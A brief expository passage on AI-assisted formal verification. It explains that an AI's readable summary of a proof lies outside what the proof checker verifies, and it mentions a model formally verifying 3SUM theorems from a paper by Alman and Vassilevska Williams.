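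An AI's summary of a proof can be wrong even if the proof is correct, because the checker doesn't check the summary. Anthropic's model verified the main 3SUM theorems after Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished writing the paper, so the formal proof covers the theorems as they appear there. To get the same assurance about a network, someone would have to turn the readable explanation back into a formal proof and check that proof.
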